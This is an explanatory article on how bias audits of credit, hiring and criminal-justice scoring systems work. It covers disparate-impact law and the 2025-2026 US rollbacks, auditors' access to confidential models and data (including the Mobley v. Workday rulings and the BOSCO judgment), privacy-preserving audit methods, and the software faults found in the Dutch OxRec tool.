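# Measuring bias in deployed credit, hiring and criminal-justice systems: what an audit can establish

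## Decision systems, disparate impact and what an audit claims

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a decision system treats or affects groups of people differently. The systems covered here score people on how likely they are to default on a loan, how well they fit a job, or how likely they are to be arrested again. Usually one company (the vendor) builds the system and another organisation (the deployer), such as a lender, employer, court or probation service, uses it. Auditors may work for either of them, for a regulator, or independently, as journalists and academics do. Whether an audit can support a claim depends on the data the auditors get and on the claim itself, since some claims need much more evidence than others.

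### From score to decision

Most of these systems work in four stages. Inputs describe the person, a model turns the inputs into a score, the deployer sets a threshold on the score, and a human or a program acts on the result.

A credit-card lender might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history, compute a 7% chance of default, and approve the application automatically because that is below its 10% limit. An employer's screening software might score 400 applications from 0 to 100, after which a recruiter reads only the top 50. The cutoff depends on the other applicants, so an application that passes one month could fail in another when the competition is stronger. A pretrial risk tool might turn a defendant's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates into a score from 1 to 6. A judge reads the score before deciding on release, but can ignore it.

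Each stage can produce a difference between groups by itself. If the lender lowers its limit from 10% to 5%, different people get credit even though the model is the same. A judge may follow high scores for some defendants and override them for others. An auditor therefore has to specify whether the test concerns the score, the threshold or the final decision, because finding no difference at one stage does not rule one out at the others.

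### Treatment and impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or age. A lender commits it by adding risk points for every woman, or by choosing a neutral-looking input, such as a postcode, to keep out Black applicants. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended that result.

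The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements disqualified Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. Most scoring models are closer to that case than to open exclusion, because they do not use race or sex as inputs but can still produce a gap between groups that no one planned.

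A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. Disparity. The person who sues identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disadvantage for a protected group.
2. Business justification. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, such as predicting default or performance in the job.
3. Less discriminatory alternative. The person who sues can still win by pointing to another rule or model that serves the same need about as well with a smaller disparity.

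Until 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, stated all three steps in one sentence. It allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect only if the practice met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means, as quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. So a gap in outcomes is enough to raise the question of whether a practice is justified, but a defendant can still show that it is.

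### One hundred borrowers

The measures auditors use all come from the same small set of counts. Suppose a lender runs a trial in which it lends to 50 people from group A and 50 from group B, whatever risk its model predicts, and records who defaults. In ordinary use, the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The model gives each person a predicted risk of default of either 10% or 60%, and flags those at 60% as high risk. After the trial, the lender will refuse applicants flagged as high risk.

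| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 6 | 18 |
| Flagged, repaid | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 4 | 2 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 36 | 18 |
| Selection rate: share of the group that gets the favourable result | 40/50 = 80% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Base rate: share of the group that defaulted | 10/50 = 20% | 20/50 = 40% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who repaid | 4/40 = 10% | 12/30 = 40% |
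| False negative rate: share not flagged among those who defaulted | 4/10 = 40% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Calibration at 60% predicted risk: share who defaulted | 6/10 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
| Calibration at 10% predicted risk: share who defaulted | 4/40 = 10% | 2/20 = 10% |

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, and here it is perfect in both groups. A vendor could truthfully report that a 60% score means the same thing in both groups. A critic could report that, among people who would have repaid, those in group B are four times as likely to be refused as those in group A. The model also misses 40% of the defaulters in group A but only 10% of those in group B. All of these findings are correct, but none of them shows why the groups differ or whether the lender should change its rule.

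### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim an auditor can make is that outcomes differ between groups. This requires the decisions, each person's group and enough people to rule out chance. The last condition is easy to neglect because auditors usually compute one number and compare it with a fixed cut-off, such as the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on gaps in selection rates. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often flag "violations" that are only noise in small groups (older women of one ethnicity, say) and miss substantial disparities in larger ones. Ferrara proposes treating the audit as a hypothesis test and stating, for each group size, the smallest disparity the data could have revealed.

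To claim that errors differ, the auditor also needs an outcome label, the recorded event that the model is built to predict. In the table, this event is a default. In criminal justice it is commonly an arrest, which is used as a proxy for a crime even though police may not notice every crime. The claim is more informative than a gap in selection rates because it compares people who later behaved alike, but it is reliable only to the extent that the label records their behavior accurately.

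A claim that the system causes the difference requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise: under another threshold, under the human process that the model replaced, or with the same application under another name. The table cannot supply this. Group B's base rate is twice group A's, so almost any rule that predicts default well would refuse more of group B, and the counts do not reveal how much of the gap comes from this model and how much from differences in the applicants' finances. (Those differences may themselves have an unjust history, but that is a claim about something other than the model.)

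Equal outcomes do not establish the cause either. As Ferrara points out, a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals. To detect this, Ferrara and colleagues calculate how much each input contributed to each decision, then train a second model to guess the person's group from those contributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, the inputs contribute differently to the original model's decisions about the two groups. This is a demanding standard, because where two groups differ in income, the contribution of income will usually differ too, and the second model can guess better than chance even when the original model applies a rule that most people would accept.

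A claim that the difference is unjustified covers the second and third steps of the legal test. It requires evidence about the deployer's purpose, how well the model serves it, and what other models could do. Statistics alone cannot establish the claim, because someone has to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce the gap by a given amount.

The strongest claim is that a particular person was wronged. Twelve members of group B were flagged and repaid, but when the lender scored them they looked exactly like the eighteen who were flagged and defaulted. The group figures do not identify anyone whom a fairer rule would have approved. To show that a particular person was wronged, an auditor has to rerun the decision from that person's file or find evidence of how the lender made it.

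The order reflects how much evidence each claim usually takes, but proving a later claim does not always require proving the earlier ones. An email in which a manager tells staff to reject older applicants can prove that one applicant was wronged even when the firm's selection rates show no gap.

### US law in late 2026

The legal significance of a disparate-impact finding changed sharply in 2025 and 2026. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority, to review pending cases that rely on it within 45 days, and to review existing consent judgments within 90 days. It also required the Attorney General to determine whether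 federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

The stated ground is that disparate-impact liability creates, in certain circumstances, a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" from any difference in outcomes, and so pushes businesses into racial balancing. This describes the three-step test poorly, since a defendant with a good business reason wins unless someone finds a workable alternative. The worry about incentives is more plausible, because a firm that wants to avoid a lawsuit can try to remove the gap before anyone asks about its reasons, and it may consider race in doing so.

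An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but for credit the administration also changed the regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, age and other traits. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the regulation, removed the test in a rule that it issued on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the new text, ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait.

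CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), the proposal that preceded the rule, bases the Bureau's case on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected trait, which the Bureau reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied solely on legislative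 history.

Critics respond with arguments from both text and history. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" is the same effects-based language that the Court used in *Griggs*. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the phrase comes from the Court's own opinion, while the clause of Title VII that the Court was applying contains the "otherwise adversely affect" wording. The historical argument is stronger. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments told courts and agencies that they were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The plaintiffs also note that in 1995 and 1997 Congress declined to pass bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The Bureau does not really dispute what the reports show, but it denies that they can make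 up for the lack of effects-based language in the statute.

The Bureau itself raised the precedent that is most awkward for it, the Supreme Court's holding in *Inclusive Communities* that section 805 of the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Section 805, which applies to home loans, forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and other traits. Its terms are close to ECOA's, and it too has no language about consequences. The Bureau replies that the Court barely explained this holding, and that section 805 is closely connected to a section that does mention consequences, whereas ECOA has no such related section. A court could accept that distinction, but the Bureau relies on it heavily even though the Supreme Court wrote little on the point.

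The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now agrees with the Bureau, though in 2018 it informally told the Bureau that the disparate-impact reading was reasonable. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) attributes the change to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law and left only the question of which reading is best. That decision also applies to the Bureau's new interpretation. Individuals can still sue under ECOA, and courts need not defer to the Bureau, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

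According to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, disparate impacts "may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination", even though only the intent creates liability. A gap measured in an audit therefore still has some value as evidence in a credit case, but someone has to connect it to intent.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of those plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and allege that they have lost work as lenders reduce their testing. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog for the lending industry, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October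 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A federal appeals court has also ruled for a lender in a private disparate-impact case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked the court to decide whether ECOA allows such claims, but the Chamber's summary, *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), records no holding on that question.

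Other federal regulators have also pulled back from disparate-impact enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces ECOA, has stopped bringing such claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

A good deal of disparate-impact law survives all the same:

- Housing. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, home-equity loans and other credit secured on a home. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's ruling. The Regulation B rule therefore bites hardest on credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit, as Consumer Finance Monitor observes.
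- Employment. Title VII provides for disparate-impact liability in express words, which Congress added in 1991. Executive Order 14281 names that section among those that agencies should enforce less, but rejected applicants can still bring their own cases.
- State law. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. New Jersey has adopted a rule that covers lending, housing and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it, on the ground that it forces lenders toward race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

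Protection against disparate impact is weaker in criminal justice. The main federal protection was a set of regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to bodies that receive federal money, including many police forces and courts. In the 2025 order, the President revoked the approval of key parts of the Justice Department's regulations and told the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending such regulations across all agencies.

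The legal weight of an audit result can therefore depend on the type of credit. If the lender in the table offers mortgages, group B's 40% selection rate against group A's 80% can open a federal disparate-impact case. If it offers credit cards, the same figures support a claim under some states' laws, and under ECOA only if a court rejects the Bureau's reading.

Indirect discrimination, European Union law's close counterpart to disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule or practice is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A claimant does not have to prove intent. Protection against race discrimination covers employment and access to goods and services, while protection based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation applies mainly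 at work.

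## Getting access to confidential models and data

The vendor and the deployer hold most of the evidence for any of the five claims an auditor might want to make. They may release anything from a page of summary figures to the model itself, and the most closely guarded material is not always the most useful. For example, an auditor who has a model's full source code but no applicants' records cannot calculate selection rates.

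### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Whether outcomes differ, in the categories the publisher chose | Any other breakdown, and any check of the figures themselves |
| Queries to the model | Whether changing one input changes the score | Selection rates among real applicants, and what the deployer does with the score |
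| Decision records | Whether outcomes differ among real applicants and, if the records include later outcomes, whether errors differ | Why the model gave those scores, unless the auditor can also rerun it |
| Documents and code | Which inputs and rules the system uses, and whether they match the law or the vendor's description | How often each rule affects each group |
| Staff | Why the deployer bought the system, how it set the threshold, when people override the score | The size of any effect |

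Published figures are weak evidence mainly because the publisher decides how to group people. Researchers at pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play short online games, reported selection rates pooled across all its clients and found no gap that would call for scrutiny under US guidance. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor's records, examined each position separately, and found such gaps in some.

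Those records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. No other kind of access would have served the same purpose. Researchers who study one employer cannot see whether the people it rejects are also rejected elsewhere, and those who send fictitious applications cannot tell how the algorithm contributed to the employer's decision. Inspecting a model outside its normal use does not show whom it rejects in practice. The pymetrics models always give the same input the same score, so the team could also calculate how every applicant would have fared at every position, including jobs they never applied for.

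Even this access had limits. Only 40% of the applicants had reported their race. The records contained pymetrics's recommendations but not the employers' decisions, so the team had to assume that "do not recommend" meant rejection. This assumption is reasonable for positions that drew 2,404 applications on average. pymetrics also advised the team to treat a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, but some employers sorted applicants into three colours or five tiers. Auditors usually have to ask staff how employers use the scores, because that information isn't in the scores or the code.

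### Queries that do not resemble the applicants

An auditor who queries a model has to invent the people in the queries, and the measured gap depends on who those people are. This makes querying less independent than it seems, even though the auditor needs only answers from the vendor.

The lender from the earlier table uses a model that approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B without using group as an input. Suppose an auditor without access to the applicants' data writes 100 financial profiles and submits each one twice, once as a member of each group. The model treats both versions the same, so the auditor measures a gap of zero. This result correctly shows no disparate treatment based on the group label itself, but it understates the gap among real applicants by 40 percentage points, because the real members of group B have different finances from those of group A.

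To state the problem generally, let *D* be the distribution of real applicants, *m* the model and *A* the group. The gap in selection rates is

$$\mu_D(m) = \left|P_D(m(X)=1 \mid A=1) - P_D(m(X)=1 \mid A=0)\right|$$

The auditor draws queries from some other distribution *D′* and therefore measures μ on *D′* instead of *D*. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove that the estimate can then be wrong by α, where α is the largest difference between the probabilities that *D* and *D′* assign to any one event. More queries from *D′* reduce sampling error but do not correct this error.

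For small groups the error can be much larger than α. Suppose a protected group makes up 10% of applicants, and the model would approve all of its real members but refuse all of the auditor's invented ones. If everything else matches, the two distributions are only 0.1 apart, yet the auditor records a selection rate of 0% for a group whose true rate is 100%.

The theorem describes a worst case, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested a realistic one. They trained a model on California census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then estimated the gap between men and women using people from each of the other states. They counted a gap above 0.2 as unfair. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were off by about 0.13 on average, and an auditor using data from any one of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have wrongly concluded that the model was unfair.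 The 0.2 limit matches the four-fifths rule only if the most selected group has a selection rate of 100%. At lower rates the rule allows a smaller gap, so errors of this size would matter even more.

### Reasons for secrecy

Vendors and deployers give four main reasons for refusing access: trade secrets, gaming by applicants, privacy and legal exposure.

A vendor may have spent years on a model that a competitor could copy in a week, which is a good reason not to publish the model's parameters. It is also a reason to limit queries, because someone who collects enough of the model's outputs can train an imitation. But the risk of copying is a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and does not sell a rival product. Many audits do not need the parameters, and a table of selection rates by group reveals almost nothing about how the model works.

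The gaming argument for secrecy is that applicants who know the rule will exploit it. If screening software rewards the word "Python", people who cannot program will add it to their CVs. The risk depends on the input. Someone who learns that late payments lower a credit score, and starts paying on time, has become a better borrower. Applicants cannot change other inputs, such as their date of birth or earlier convictions. Giving an auditor access creates this risk only if the auditor's report reveals the rule to applicants.

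Privacy is a more serious concern because an audit needs the details people most want to protect, such as income, health, race and criminal history. Deleting names is often not enough, since a postcode, a date of birth and a job title may identify someone. Auditors can work on the deployer's own computers and take away only totals, or accept data to which the deployer has added random noise. Both methods work well for large groups, but in a group of 30, the noise needed to protect the members may hide the disparity the auditor is looking for.

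A confidentiality agreement does little to address the fourth reason. A firm that tests its model and finds a disparity has created evidence against itself, and if every internal test could end up in court, some firms would stop testing. But CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), written for employers, warns that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from a firm's failure to keep the relevant data. Firms still have an incentive not to test, and in 2026 a US court had to decide how far the law should protect those that do.

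### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the recruiting-software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. The plaintiffs therefore need statistics, and plenty of data exists. A Workday witness testified that more than 356 million applications passed through its recruiting product in 2024.

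The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests, its customers' applicant data, and the workforce reports Workday had prepared for the federal government. In an earlier order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had put off deciding on the tests and asked for further argument. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on all three requests in an order filed on 29 May 2026.

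The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for Workday's bias tests. Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job, and claimed that the tests were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. The plaintiffs replied that privilege covers communications, not facts, and that code written by data scientists is an engineering product. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge was persuaded because Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the tests were for legal advice rather than a business purpose, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

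The order does not make raw applicant data privileged. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that the judge relied on an earlier case in which the other side could obtain the raw data behind a statistical analysis, but not the lawyers' choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, because those choices can reveal their thinking. This reasoning fits the selection of data better than the results. A list of the comparisons a lawyer ordered may well expose a legal theory, but a selection rate for applicants over 40 exposes much less. The order still protects the compiled data, the code and the results.

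The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege, chiefly by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". The judge disagreed, because Workday had only mentioned that the tests existed, and only outside the lawsuit. If Workday argued in court that the tests found no bias, it might have to hand them over.

The judge concluded that Workday did not have control of its customers' applicant data. Under the federal rules, a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and the judge took control to mean a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their content. Workday may disclose confidential information when the law requires it, but Favro points out in *AI Governance* that customers can ask a court to stop the disclosure.

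The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers. Workday had suggested this, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). But some of the subpoenaed companies told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the two sides to resolve this together.

The plaintiffs won only the request for workforce filings. These are Workday's EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by race, sex and type of job, and its records for the office that oversees federal contractors. The judge reasoned that Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the filings are relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for the other material, because the EEO-1 reports leave out rejected applicants and the contractor records, which can include applicants, cover only jobs at Workday.

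Each ruling is defensible by itself, but together they left the plaintiffs without Workday's tests and, unless hundreds of employers cooperate, without the data to run their own. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, reports that District Judge Rita Lin left the privilege ruling in place on 24 June 2026, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is likely to influence companies. Houston Harbaugh already advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators. A company that follows this advice could look for problems in private and publish only the results of the tests that the law requires. Companies may well test more as a result, but outsiders will learn less from the testing.

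In March 2026 Judge Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday* that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed but struck out a new theory that treated Workday as a direct employer (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of a nationwide class.

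Workday opposed that request on 10 November. It also asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). To belong to the group, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence of this. But applicants have no way of knowing whether a feature scored them, so the evidence would have to come from Workday or the employer. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. The customers' records might not have included it either, since employers often do not ask applicants their age. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

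### Agreements, court orders and inspections

The simplest solution is a contract that lets researchers see confidential material but gives the company no control over what they conclude. Under their agreement with pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues accepted non-disclosure terms covering proprietary information and had access until the end of 2025, and the company could not edit, restrict or veto the research. If the company had a veto, readers would see only the studies it liked. Even without one, vendors who expect bad results can refuse to sign, so the findings from those who agree may not be typical of the industry. Such research can also be slow. The pymetrics records end in December 2022, and the study came out in June 2026.

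A judge can compel a company to produce material and issue a protective order that limits who may see it, often to the other side's lawyers and experts. This deals reasonably well with trade secrets and privacy. A protective order would not have helped the plaintiffs in Mobley, because privilege protects a document even from an opponent who promises to keep it secret, and a company cannot hand over data it does not control. A protective order can also prevent the experts from publishing what they found, so the public may learn nothing if the case settles.

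A regulator with inspection powers can examine a company's system without the company's consent or a lawsuit. It can also compare several firms and interview their staff. Dutch inspectors took this approach with OxRec, a tool that the probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. The EU's AI Act allows authorities to demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. Inspection is probably the best compromise between secrecy and scrutiny in principle, but its value depends on whether the regulator wants to investigate. US federal agencies that have given up disparate-impact enforcement have little reason to look for disparate impact. Even an active regulator may keep its findings confidential.

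### Publishing the code: the BOSCO judgment

Publication is the broadest form of access, and Spain's Supreme Court has ordered the government to disclose the source code of one system, BOSCO. Electricity suppliers use BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked for the code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and the test results, but not to the code.

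Two lower courts upheld the refusal, for reasons set out in the Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). They held that intellectual property protects the code even though the state owns it. They also accepted a government expert's warning that attackers could study the code, find an unknown flaw and reach connected databases, including tax records and data on disability and gender violence. The appeal court added that secrecy did not weaken legal control, because a judge could still review any individual decision that BOSCO helped to produce.

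That last argument is the least convincing. A household will challenge a refusal only if it suspects a mistake, whereas someone reading the code could find an error that affects thousands of households. The security argument is stronger, but it would apply to almost any government software, and many secure systems run on code that anyone can read.

On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overturned the lower courts and held that Civio should receive the code. It described access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can exercise against public bodies. According to Civio (2025), the court rejected national security and intellectual property as absolute limits on that right. The court reached its decision by weighing the interests on each side, so the judgment does not make all government code public. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026)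 reports that Civio is preparing new requests that cite the judgment, including requests about algorithms in social security and public employment services.

This remedy suits BOSCO unusually well. The law defines who qualifies, so a reader can compare the code with the law line by line. Most credit and hiring models learn their rules from data, and those rules are in the fitted parameters, which may number in the millions, rather than in the training code. The judgment also concerns a right against public bodies, so it gives no one access to the code of a private lender or a vendor such as Workday.

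### Sharing altered data and proving fairness without disclosure

Two technical methods are designed to let auditors test a model for bias without access to the model or the real records. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose the simpler one. The auditor names the protected group and the number of records needed, and the company runs its model on its own data. The company then releases either noisy versions of the records or synthetic records with the same statistical patterns. Because the company's data comes from real applicants, the auditor avoids the error that invented queries cause.

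The company can add noise to its records using a rule that the auditor knows how to reverse. Suppose it keeps each "approved" or "refused" entry with probability 75% and flips it otherwise. If the true selection rate is 40%, the altered records will show about 45% (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60%). The auditor knows the 75%, so they can solve for the original 40% without being sure what happened to any one person. The company alters the group labels in a similar way, and the auditor corrects for that too. Estimates become less precise as the noise grows, so the method needs many records. The auditor must also trust the company, because they never query the model and cannot tell whether the company altered the records honestly.

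A zero-knowledge proof removes part of that need for trust. It is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For a lender it would work roughly as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, *c* = Commit(*m*, *r*), where *m* stands for the model's parameters and *r* for a random number. The commitment does not reveal the model, but the lender cannot later pretend that it belongs to a different one.
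2. The lender and the auditor agree on the test data and on a condition, for example that the less selected group's selection rate is at least 80% of the other group's.
3. The lender computes a proof of the statement "I know an *m* and an *r* that produce *c*, and *m* meets the condition on this data."
4. The auditor checks the proof with a public procedure. If the statement is false, the lender has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

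The test data can also stay secret if the lender commits to it in the same way. The auditor then knows that the committed model meets the condition on the committed data. This is stronger evidence than a vendor's assurance because no one can fake the arithmetic.

The proof does not establish that the data represents real applicants. The lender could not prove the condition using all 100 borrowers from the earlier table, because group B's selection rate is half of group A's. But it could test the model on all 50 people from group A and only 25 from group B, consisting of the 20 it would approve and 5 of the 30 it would refuse. Both selection rates would then be 80%, and the proof would be valid. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the data, but must then again guess what the applicants look like.

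A better design would make the lender commit to each application when it arrives and give the applicant a receipt. The lender could not drop inconvenient cases later, and an auditor could contact a sample of applicants to check that their applications are in the data. The proof would still rely on the recorded race, sex and repayment history being accurate. It would not show whether a remaining gap is justified, or what a loan officer does after seeing the score.

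A proof about the committed model does not show that the lender uses that model, because the lender could commit to one model and make its decisions with another. To rule this out, the lender could attach to every decision a second proof that the committed model produced the score. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The amount is manageable for a credit scorecard with a few dozen inputs but can be very high for a large neural network. With every other kind of access, an auditor must also confirm that the tested model is the deployed one, because a system may behave differently when someone tests it.

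## Checking that the system computes what it should

Before comparing groups, an auditor should check that the deployed system works as designed. Some faults affect everyone, and a comparison between groups can miss them. If a bug made the lender's software flag all 100 borrowers in the earlier example, both selection rates would fall to zero and the gap between groups A and B would disappear. Other faults create a gap that the model would not produce. If the software misreads repayment records from one bank, and most of that bank's customers belong to group B, the audit will find a disparity that the lender can remove by fixing how the software reads those records. Auditors can look for such faults without data on race or sex, which they often lack.

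### Faults and how to find them

Many faults are ordinary programming mistakes. A programmer may copy a formula wrongly or type in the wrong weight, the number that determines how much an input counts. One office may enter income per month and another per year. If a variable the model expects is missing, the software may fill in the same default for everyone. But a model can run as written and still be wrong for the people it scores, because its developers fitted it to a different population or because conditions have changed since then (drift).

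The check has four parts:

1. Recompute scores. The auditor takes a sample of real cases, goes back to the original documents, and calculates each score without using the deployer's software. Starting from the deployer's database would leave data-entry errors in place.
2. Compare the code with the published model, weight by weight, including how it treats missing answers and borderline values.
3. Test calibration on local data. If 100 people had a predicted risk of 20% and only 10 reoffended, the model overstated their risk. (Comparing calibration between protected groups is a separate test, for bias.)
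4. Repeat the check after every change to the model, the software or the forms, and at regular intervals even if nobody has changed anything.

Auditors can recompute scores and read code in days, but neither check will reveal drift. Testing calibration can reveal it, but is slow. If a tool predicts reoffending within two years, auditors can test it only on people it scored at least two years ago.

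### OxRec

The Dutch probation service's OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) shows what happens without these checks. The tool uses 13 inputs, such as age, sex, earlier violence, income and drug use, to estimate the chance that a suspect or offender will commit another offence within one or two years. It labels the two-year risk of any new offence as low if it is below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above 50%. The service adopted OxRec in 2018 and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Staff had to complete it for every advisory report, and the reports go to prosecutors and judges.

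In 2025 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the tool's source code, version history and training material. Its findings, in Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, came out in February 2026. The inspectors found three faults in the software, all dating from 2018:

- The software swapped two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who had not been in prison and vice versa. This overstated the risk of non-prisoners and understated that of prisoners.
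- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners.
- It used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of 0.571 when predicting any new offence, which understated the risk of people with a drug problem.

Anyone can check the effect of the swap, because the tool's developers published both formulas. They appear in a test of OxRec on Dutch data by Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*. If *x* is the sum of a person's weights, the risk of any new offence within two years is

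$$P_{\text{prisoner}} = 1 - 0.4450^{\exp(0.8604\,(x - 0.0392))}$$

$$P_{\text{non-prisoner}} = 1 - 0.5612^{\exp(0.7741\,(x - 0.0392))}$$

The numbers 0.4450 and 0.5612 are the chances of going two years without a new offence when the exponent is 1. A higher *x* lowers those chances. For someone whose weights sum to zero, the prisoners' formula gives a risk of 54% and the probation formula gives 43%. The software therefore labelled a person on probation with that sum high risk when the label should have been medium. The wrong drug weight has a much smaller effect. If drug misuse adds the only non-zero weight, the error lowers the calculated risk by less than two percentage points under either formula.

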